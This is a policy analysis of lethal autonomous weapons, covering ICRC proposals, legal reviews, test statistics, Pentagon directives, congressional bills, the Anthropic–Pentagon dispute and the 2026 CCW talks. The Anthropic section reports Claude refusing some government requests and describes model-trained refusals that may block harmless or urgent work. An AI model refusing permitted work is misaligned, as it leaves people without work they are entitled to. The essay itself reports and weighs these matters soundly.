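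Judging whether a civilian may be attacked is even harder. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The law protects him from attack if he means to sell them for personal profit, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he is directly participating in hostilities and may be attacked while he does so. A camera cannot detect his motive, and human soldiers may struggle to judge it too.

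The problem is worse when many weapons attack together. The law forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm that cannot recognise surrender or wounds might keep attacking until everyone in a trench was dead, even if its commander had not ordered this.

The ICRC also draws on the history of landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons because their victims set them off. In 1980 and 1996, states agreed on restrictions such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stayed active. In 1997, most states decided that restrictions were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned them, but not mines triggered by vehicles. The ICRC's proposed rule makes the same distinction. Its working paper adds that police forces, criminals and armed groups could also acquire weapons that target people.

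The ban concerns what triggers the weapon, so an autonomous weapon could still destroy a tank and kill its crew. A tank usually remains a military object from one hour to the next, while a person's status is far less stable, so there is a reason to treat the two differently even if the distinction may look arbitrary.

### Targets that are military by nature

The other proposed rule would require "that the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". Missiles, tanks, military radars and warships are in this category because they are military regardless of how they are being used at the time. Other objects, such as a hill, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross or a hotel where soldiers are staying, become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The hotel stops being a target when the soldiers leave, unless another military reason to target it remains,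 but an autonomous weapon launched before then will not detect that they have left.

The rule would exclude an ordinary civilian truck even while it carried soldiers, though someone could still attack the truck with a weapon whose operator selects the target. The rule would have helped less with the farmer's repainted army truck, which resembles a military object but is no longer one. It also does not settle whether an attack is proportionate, because a tank can be parked beside a school.

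An opponent could object that the rule rewards an enemy who moves troops in buses and pickup trucks. The objection is partly right, because those vehicles would be safe from one class of weapon. But existing law already provides some of this protection. In cases of doubt, attackers must presume that objects normally used by civilians are civilian, so they already need evidence about the particular bus.

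The ICRC says both rules follow present practice, in which armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against military objects, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always with someone supervising. It worries that this practice is changing as forces develop swarms and offensive loitering munitions.

### The military objections

A rule that someone must always be able to intervene is hard to follow when communications fail. Hepworth and colleagues argue that control may be impossible where continuous contact is impossible, and that an enemy will deliberately attack the link. This is a good reason not to require a live link for every weapon, but a weak objection to limits on target type, duration or number of attacks, because the weapon's own software can apply those without a radio. The ICRC already allows for weapons that users cannot deactivate, provided they destroy or neutralise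 themselves.

The argument from speed has a similar scope. The Lieber Institute article warns that a rigid requirement for human control could force operators to do everything manually as fast threats approach. None of the three standards clearly requires this, and neither ICRC rule would stop a ship from shooting down missiles automatically. Speed is a weaker argument for weapons that target people. A soldier running at five metres a second takes 100 seconds to cross 500 metres of open ground, five times as long as the ship's crew had to decide in the earlier missile example. But many attackers at once could still overwhelm a small garrison.

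The ICRC does not accept that a weapon's speed excuses its user from taking precautions. The law may require a commander to choose a slower weapon if using it is feasible and would let someone stop the attack.

If autonomous weapons were proved to be more precise, that would be the most important objection to a ban on those triggered by a person's presence, because the ban would apply even to a future drone that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, that it saw no convincing case for new bans, and that states should choose their own forms of control, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

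The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* argues that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning about manufacturers' promises, but it doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, because those wars also involved ordinary bombs and commanders who accepted high civilian losses.

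Much depends on what the drone would replace. An infantry soldier a few metres from a trench can see that someone is surrendering, so replacing the soldier with a drone could remove an important protection. An artillery shell can't recognise surrender any better than the drone can, and it may kill more people nearby, so the drone might save lives if a commander would otherwise shell the trench. The ICRC can answer that an officer decides when and where each shell lands, but that does little to protect someone trying to surrender under shelling.

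American diplomats also argue that fixed standards would handicap their forces against enemies who ignore those standards. The ICRC acknowledges that a version of this problem has hampered the elimination of anti-personnel mines, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do. It therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people before armed forces come to depend on them, as states did with blinding lasers in 1995.

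The ban on blinding lasers may be too hopeful a precedent for limiting autonomous weapons. Armies probably gave up little by accepting that ban, whereas many forces already fly drones with software that finds targets for a human operator. The British doctrine note of 2011 had a point when it described moving from there to attacks without human approval as a small step.

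## Legal review, testing and approval before use

Limits on what a weapon may target and where it may operate protect civilians only if the weapon stays within them, so someone has to check the weapon before a commander relies on it. Lawyers review the design, engineers test the weapon, and officials decide whether to approve it for use.

### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons. In Britain, for example, military lawyers at a defence ministry doctrine centre do most of the reviews. No international body checks the results, and states don't have to publish them.

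Reviewers ask whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The answers may hold for decades for a rifle, but for a weapon that picks its own targets they depend on where and for how long it flies. A munition that seeks out radars might pass review for use over open desert but fail for use over a city. A useful review would therefore attach conditions, such as a maximum flight time, and record the evidence behind them.

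Perhaps two or three dozen of the protocol's more than 170 parties are known to review weapons regularly, though others may do so without disclosing it. The United States is not a party but requires legal reviews under its own policy. According to the Lieber Institute, US diplomats in Geneva cite these reviews as part of the case against new rules. That argument would be stronger if more states held reviews and outsiders could read them.

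### Software that changes after approval

Suppose reviewers approve a munition in March, and in April the developer retrains its recognition model on pictures of a new enemy truck. The munition may now recognise that truck but also start mistaking similar civilian trucks for it. The airframe and warhead are the same, but the March review provides little evidence of how the April version behaves.

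A full legal review of every update would delay repairs to known faults. But developers cannot always tell in advance which updates are important enough to review, because a small change in training data can alter a neural network in ways they did not predict. A workable compromise might be to run every version through the same tests and reopen the legal review if the results change or the armed force wants to use the weapon somewhere new.

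The Pentagon has adopted a faster procedure for reviewing weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of his counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the Pentagon's announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

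A gun like the Bullfrog would clearly be a new configuration if it were changed so that it no longer waited for an operator's order. A retrained model is harder to classify, because the service may need the safety review to find out whether retraining created a new risk.

The memo also tells officials to treat delay as a risk and to explain any refusal in writing. This is reasonable because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that would have protected them. But if refusing takes more work than approving, officials will probably approve more of the doubtful systems.

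### What a test can show

Engineers could test a weapon on 300 civilian vehicles, chosen at random from the kinds it will meet, and see it attack none of them even though its failure rate is well above zero. A weapon that attacks 1 civilian vehicle in 100 would pass this test about 5 per cent of the time.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

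*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The last column of the table applies this bound to the earlier example of a two-hour flight during which 80 civilian vehicles enter the area.

| Trials, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of at least one mistaken attack in two hours, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 24,000 | 0.0125% | 1% |

A perfect score in 300 trials cannot rule out that a weapon would attack a civilian vehicle on more than half of its flights. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so engineers would need roughly 4,700 trials to get back to 0.1 per cent. If they fix the fault and retrain the model, the count strictly speaking starts again, because they have a new version.

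The trials must also be independent. If engineers photograph 30 trucks 100 times each, they have 3,000 images, but the model may make the same mistake in every image of one truck. In the worst case, the images amount to only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

The bound on the failure rate holds only for the conditions tested, so trials in clear weather give no bound for hazy days. Engineers can add haze to the tests, but an enemy will look for conditions they left out. It can repaint its trucks, build decoys or jam a sensor, and it will reuse any trick that works. The system will then fail much more often in combat than on a random sample of traffic.

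Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded American weapons into killing civilians, so that allied governments would restrict US bases or flights. Tests can include a team that tries to fool the weapon. Every failure the team causes is useful, but if it causes none, it may have missed a trick that the enemy will find. Simulations can run 24,000 trials overnight, but they test the weapon only against camouflage as the programmers imagine it.

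### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons aims "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, in wording the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. According to Breaking Defense, the January 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to help them, but no major new limits.

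Unless exempt, autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the area and time its commander intends and, if it cannot, will stop or request instructions.

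The exemptions cover many of the weapons already in use.

| System | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Phalanx defending a crewed ship, with its crew supervising | No. The directive exempts supervised local defence against incoming objects |
| Bullfrog, with an operator ordering each shot | No. It is semi-autonomous |
| Munition that finds and attacks radars by itself | Yes |
| Drone that hunts people by itself | Yes |
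| Maven | No. The directive covers weapons, and Maven only proposes targets |

Exempting Phalanx from senior review is sensible because a missile is an object and the crew is at risk. A Bullfrog that fired automatically at drones attacking a staffed base would probably be exempt for the same reason if an operator supervised it, but it would still need legal review and testing. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

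Maven's exclusion is harder to justify because its software determines so much before a person sees a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. That would bring the detection threshold and the ranking of targets under review, but it would also require three of the Pentagon's busiest officials to review a lot of ordinary staff software.

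The directive requires realistic tests, including tests against an adversary who adapts, and new tests after the software changes or learns. But it sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so 300 trials might be enough for one programme while another needs 3,000. Outsiders can't find out how many trials a programme required, because Pentagon officials won't identify the weapons that have been reviewed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials had repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review.

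The Pentagon's separate "responsible AI" guidelines are not binding. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

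### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. How the new directive balances speed against those requirements will depend largely on its provisions for senior review and testing. A week after the signing, Gallego asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire resulting from the recommendations of decision-support systems.

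The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had not released a revision by late September, the news agency IANS reported, and none had appeared publicly by early December.

Officials may still have changed the policy. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine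 is about future systems and the official was describing current ones.

The Pentagon has moved faster on its organisation. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Under a memo of 30 November, it should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The project's leaders wrote that the Pentagon will choose which systems to buy in quantity based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance" (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*).

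Combat exposes weapons to conditions that no test range can copy, but it gives little evidence about civilian deaths unless someone investigates the strikes. The office preparing the new command may influence testing priorities for several years, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The office has a reason to prefer short tests because its task is to get autonomous weapons to troops quickly.

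### British and Australian policy

The British defence ministry asks for "appropriate human oversight" in its main AI policy, JSP 936, which dates from November 2024. In its wider doctrine, it promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The ministry has in effect combined the competing phrases, so a programme manager could reasonably ask which one to follow.

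JSP 936 covers AI throughout British defence, so it would apply to a British system like Maven, whereas the American directive does not cover Maven. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, so its weapons reviews are a treaty obligation and not just a policy that a minister could withdraw. The Cove describes Australia's position as closer to the American one and "permissive in form".

### Bills in Congress

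A defense secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, which is the main reason some senators want its contents in law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the text. It repeats the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" without fixing a level, but also lists features that inspectors could check:

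- operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its attack
- a fail-safe must allow manual control
- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The bill would also write the existing review process into law and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register could be the most useful part, because near misses are much more common than disasters and almost never become public. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

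The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Even without the cut, running thousands of trials for each software version would strain the office.

The House version is vaguer. It requires the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets the Pentagon decide how.

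Neither version is law as of 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's vote to open debate on its own bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the Senate has not returned to it. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise, but both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from then, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal behind most of the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee, so the framework would have a good chance of returning if the bills expire. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

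### Safeguards in procurement contracts

The Pentagon can also impose safeguards through its contracts, without waiting for Congress. It could pay a developer only after a set number of successful trials, and require notice of each new software version and an on-screen warning for every weakness the developer knows about. Such a warning would have alerted the reviewer in the earlier case of the old army trucks. Contracts also need to give the government access to test data and sensor logs. Otherwise, the manufacturer may own the evidence that investigators need after a bad strike.

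A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 sets approval and record-keeping rules for developers who write software with AI tools. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and projects must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records would help an investigator, though they don't show that the software is safe.

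The June presidential memorandum uses contracts for a different purpose, to protect the government from its suppliers. It calls for clauses that stop any company from disabling, degrading or secretly modifying an AI system that troops depend on. These clauses matter to commanders because a supplier might otherwise switch off a system in the middle of an operation, but they don't protect civilians near the target.

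### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, began over contract terms. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, but six months later it insisted on "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court petition in which Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws on 4 March 2026.

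Anthropic argues that current AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates people's rights. The Pentagon says private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers said Anthropic's restrictions left the armed forces unsure how they could use Claude and might disable systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). There was some evidence for that worry, as Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that supports the Pentagon.

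Two courts have ruled differently under the two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against a critic. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that she had written in an earlier ruling that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns.

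On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case is about adversaries, while the law in this case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law looks at the company's actions regardless of its motives, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it.

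Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that all its judges would probably rehear the case. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, which is a rather small number to predict from.

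### What a supplier's terms can secure

A company's terms can keep its own product out of a weapon as long as the customer accepts them, but the customer can go to a competitor and build the weapon anyway. After the talks with Anthropic failed, the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI that refers to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute. If that agreement follows the policy as it changes, loosening Directive 3000.09 would also loosen the contract's requirements.

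Terms are also hard to enforce because a supplier usually can't see what a customer does on a classified network. The supplier can train the model to refuse certain tasks, which requires no monitoring, but the model may then refuse harmless or urgent work. The appeals court counted such built-in restrictions as a security risk even if the supplier has no access to the model after delivery. Unless the full court disagrees, suppliers who rely on these restrictions risk exclusion from defence work.

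Even a perfectly enforced ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover most of today's AI-assisted targeting. US forces used Claude within Maven during the Iran campaign, where people formally approved the strikes. A reviewer who approves a target every 30 seconds would not breach such a ban. A supplier worried about rushed approvals would need terms on staffing and review time. The Pentagon would probably resist those terms even more strongly than the ban, because they would let a company tell commanders how to run a headquarters.

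The Pentagon has a strong argument that elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight. That argument would be more reassuring if the government's limits were in a statute instead of a directive that officials can rewrite. But Anthropic's claim about reliability is a factual one, and neither a contract nor a court can settle it. Testing could at least narrow the disagreement. If a language model chose targets in 3,000 independent and realistic trials without a serious error, Anthropic's objection would be weaker, though an enemy could still change the conditions. No such test appears to be public.

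## The negotiations on an international instrument

A directive or a supplier's contract restricts only one country's forces, and those forces will be reluctant to accept limits that their enemies ignore. An international instrument could apply the same limits to many armed forces. States have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to spend another two years developing it, but they did not agree on whether it will be legally binding.

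### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework for separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among those covered by existing protocols. A state can join the convention and decline some of its protocols, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.

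The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal, as Khaama Press points out. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the 128 parties as ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, which would be a majority if the parties voted.

Disputes over procedure can also use up time meant for substance. In 2025 the annual meeting of the parties skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. That year's conference on the mines protocol had no consensus on the agenda or the rules of procedure, according to the CCW record.

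The same rule keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, because nobody can outvote them. Singapore's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most able to develop and use these weapons, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

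### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Most proposals follow a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. The disagreement is mainly about how many to ban.

A narrow ban would cover only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as one that cannot tell a tank from a bus. IHL already forbids those, so the ban would mostly confirm an existing rule. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A drone that targets people would be illegal wherever it was used, whereas under the narrow ban its owner could argue that it was lawful against soldiers in an isolated trench. Either ban would allow a munition that targets radars, with limits on where and how long it flies.

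### From 2013 to the 2024–2026 mandate

CCW parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, set up the expert group in 2016 and endorsed its guiding principles in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the 2021 Review Conference failed to agree on any limits because Russia, the United States and others resisted them, and it sent the subject back to the experts. In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the CCW's *Final report* (2025). The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who drafted a "rolling text" and revised it after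 each round. Support for negotiating a treaty from that text grew from just over 40 states to more than 70 in one week in March 2026, when a group of African states joined the call, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

### Three versions of the text

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The table compares the report with the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 and the chair's draft of July 2026. The entries for the final report rely on delegates' descriptions in the United Nations transcript. Those for July rely on the ICRC working paper and on In den Bosch's account of his later changes, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland mentioned two of the provisions as part of an earlier version from June.

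| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes, based on what a system "is capable of" |
| Human judgement and control | Yes, with five measures | Yes, with detailed measures | Yes, with fewer measures |
| Bans on weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Yes | Yes | Yes, in weaker wording |
| Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | No |
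| Restriction to military objects | Yes | No | No |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No | Yes | No |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | In the June version | No |
| Duty not to make or transfer unlawful weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human approval before a weapon changes its own mission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal review after major modifications | Yes | In the June version | No |
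| Responsibility stays with people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### What the characterisation covers

The agreed characterisation is the main achievement of the three years. Before the group adopted it, In den Bosch put several understandings on record, which appear in a United Nations transcript. The characterisation depends on what a system can do, and the group rejected proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a drone by saying it designed the drone for surveillance.

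A weapon sent against a "specific group of targets" falls outside the characterisation. In den Bosch explained that the phrase covers a formation the attackers have picked out, but not a whole class of targets. The Pentagon distinguishes the two in much the same way, which probably made the characterisation easier for the United States to accept.

The capability test does not settle whether a weapon counts when its autonomy is switched off. Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, so it seems to count even though an operator decides whether it attacks. The Bullfrog's status is less clear because its maker says software stops it from firing without an order. In den Bosch's recorded explanation does not cover functions that the owner has locked but could unlock.

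#### Wording that disappeared twice

Reliability means a weapon keeps working as intended, and predictability means its users can tell beforehand what it will do. Explainability means someone can give the reasons for its behaviour afterwards, and traceability means investigators can follow an outcome back through the data and decisions that led to it.

The December version of the text left out reliability, predictability and traceability, and participants objected in January, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, put the terms back. Some delegations then argued that they were not part of IHL and had no shared meaning, so on 3 September he tried to keep them by defining them more closely. By the following night, the text no longer included them. Brazil complained in September that every earlier version had mentioned the terms, though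 the December version had not.

In den Bosch said the final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances, which overlaps with predictability. A substitute for traceability is harder to find. If an autonomous weapon hits a bus, investigators need its sensor data and software version, but no state that described the report mentioned a duty to keep these records.

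#### Deleting a paragraph over one verb

In December, the paragraph on manufacture and transfer stated that states "shall" refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but In den Bosch thought that "should" might weaken duties that states already had. To reach consensus, he deleted the paragraph and left the subject for later negotiations, to the regret of Austria and Brazil.

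Other cuts came even later. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Delegates disagreed afterwards about how much damage the cuts had done. France and Spain said the report followed the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that it did not.

Indiscriminate weapons were unlawful before the expert group met and remain so, because dropping a ban from the report does not make any weapon legal. But the report was meant as a starting point for an instrument, so supporters of the missing provisions will have to win the same arguments again.

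### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the Review Conference endorse its text and decide by consensus what to do next. Before the conference opened on 16 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

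The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Over the next two years the expert group will work on an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something else, Anews reports.

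The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, which covered only the "elements" of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the agreement creates no new restrictions.

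The difference between "develop" and "negotiate" could matter in 2028, when a state that does not want a treaty will be able to say it never agreed to negotiate one, even though the two words may describe much the same work.

Press accounts of the outcome do not mention whether the conference endorsed the September text. An endorsement would make it harder for a state to start again from nothing, but a state could still do so, because the expert group had recommended endorsing the text "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

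According to Nakamitsu, disputes over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention as a whole, which is the main purpose of a review conference.

### Why states disagree

#### Whether existing law is enough

Russia, which wants no new bans, regards the CCW as the best forum for the subject and says that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia can block any decision in the CCW, so this position carries little risk for it.

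The United States was more accommodating in September. It praised the report and asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and smaller groups for legal and technical questions. It wanted states to work out in more detail how existing IHL applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also wanted them to exchange information voluntarily about their practice. In 2021, according to Stern, American diplomats said that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires.

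This has some merit. If states disagree about when a retrained model counts as a new weapon, a treaty that repeats the word "modification" will not settle the disagreement. But lack of time cannot fully explain the gaps in the September report. States had provisionally agreed in December that someone must review modifications with a significant effect on targeting, and nine months later they removed that wording.

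Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. It said that "must" in the report binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, and that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor a basis for one. Austria accepted the report the same evening but regards it as the basis for negotiating a binding instrument.

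In a short statement, China supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention and said it wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. This position is compatible with either a treaty or many more years of talks.

#### Whether to start before everyone is ready

Austria thinks more discussion will not resolve the remaining disputes. It fears a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that would undermine international law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria answered the claim that international humanitarian law is already sufficient by saying in 2025 that states had often added to it in response to humanitarian problems, and that doing so was their job.

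Brazil wants a binding protocol and said in September that it would not accept another mandate merely to deliberate. In November it accepted a mandate somewhere between deliberating and negotiating a binding protocol. The ICRC's delegate stressed at the September meeting that the expert group's task was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". In the ICRC's view, states can settle the open questions, including bans on unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, during negotiations.

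Stop Killer Robots bases its case partly on accountability. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be responsible for what a weapon does only if they have meaningful control over it, which requires users to understand how it works. The earlier example of a reviewer with 30 seconds per target supports the point about understanding, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have helped that reviewer, who was using decision-support software.

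India worries that new rules could stigmatise useful technology and stresses that states face different threats. It would rather the expert group keep deliberating and compare how countries apply the principles they have already accepted. This might produce useful information, but a country could take part for years without changing its practices.

### Why verification is hard

Inspectors can verify a missile treaty partly by counting and measuring launchers, then repeating the count the next year. This method may not work for autonomous weapons, because an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one and differ only in its software.

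If a country secretly loaded banned software for hunting people onto 50 of its 1,000 identical drones, inspectors who could recognise the software and examined 50 drones at random would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one that carried it. But if the country kept the software on a server and could install it within an hour, inspectors could examine every drone and find nothing.

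Access to the code would solve only part of the problem. Inspectors cannot tell from a neural network's weights what it has learned, so they would have to test the drone, for example by cutting its radio link and flying it past dummies in uniform. The test would show only how one version of the model behaves in one place. Armed forces also have a good reason to refuse such tests, because an enemy who learned what the model fails to recognise could disguise its trucks accordingly. Turkey put on record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

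Evidence from the battlefield can be just as ambiguous. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same crater as one whose operator locked onto it before the link failed. If investigators recover the wreck with its memory intact, they may learn what the drone could do but not which mode it was in.

The capability test in the new characterisation makes one part of verification easier, because an inspector does not have to prove how the owner had set the weapon. Limits on use are harder to check, because an outsider who sees a munition crash cannot directly tell whether its commander had confined it to one district for two hours or let it roam for two days.

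States could require each other to keep mission logs and software records, investigate their own incidents and report the results. The December text already asked for internal investigations, and the American proposal for voluntary exchanges would add some openness. Like the ban on blinding lasers, this arrangement would have no inspectors, and it would not catch a government determined to lie. It could still influence armed forces that want to obey the law, and their lawyers would have a written standard to cite when they objected to a weapon.

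### The mines precedent

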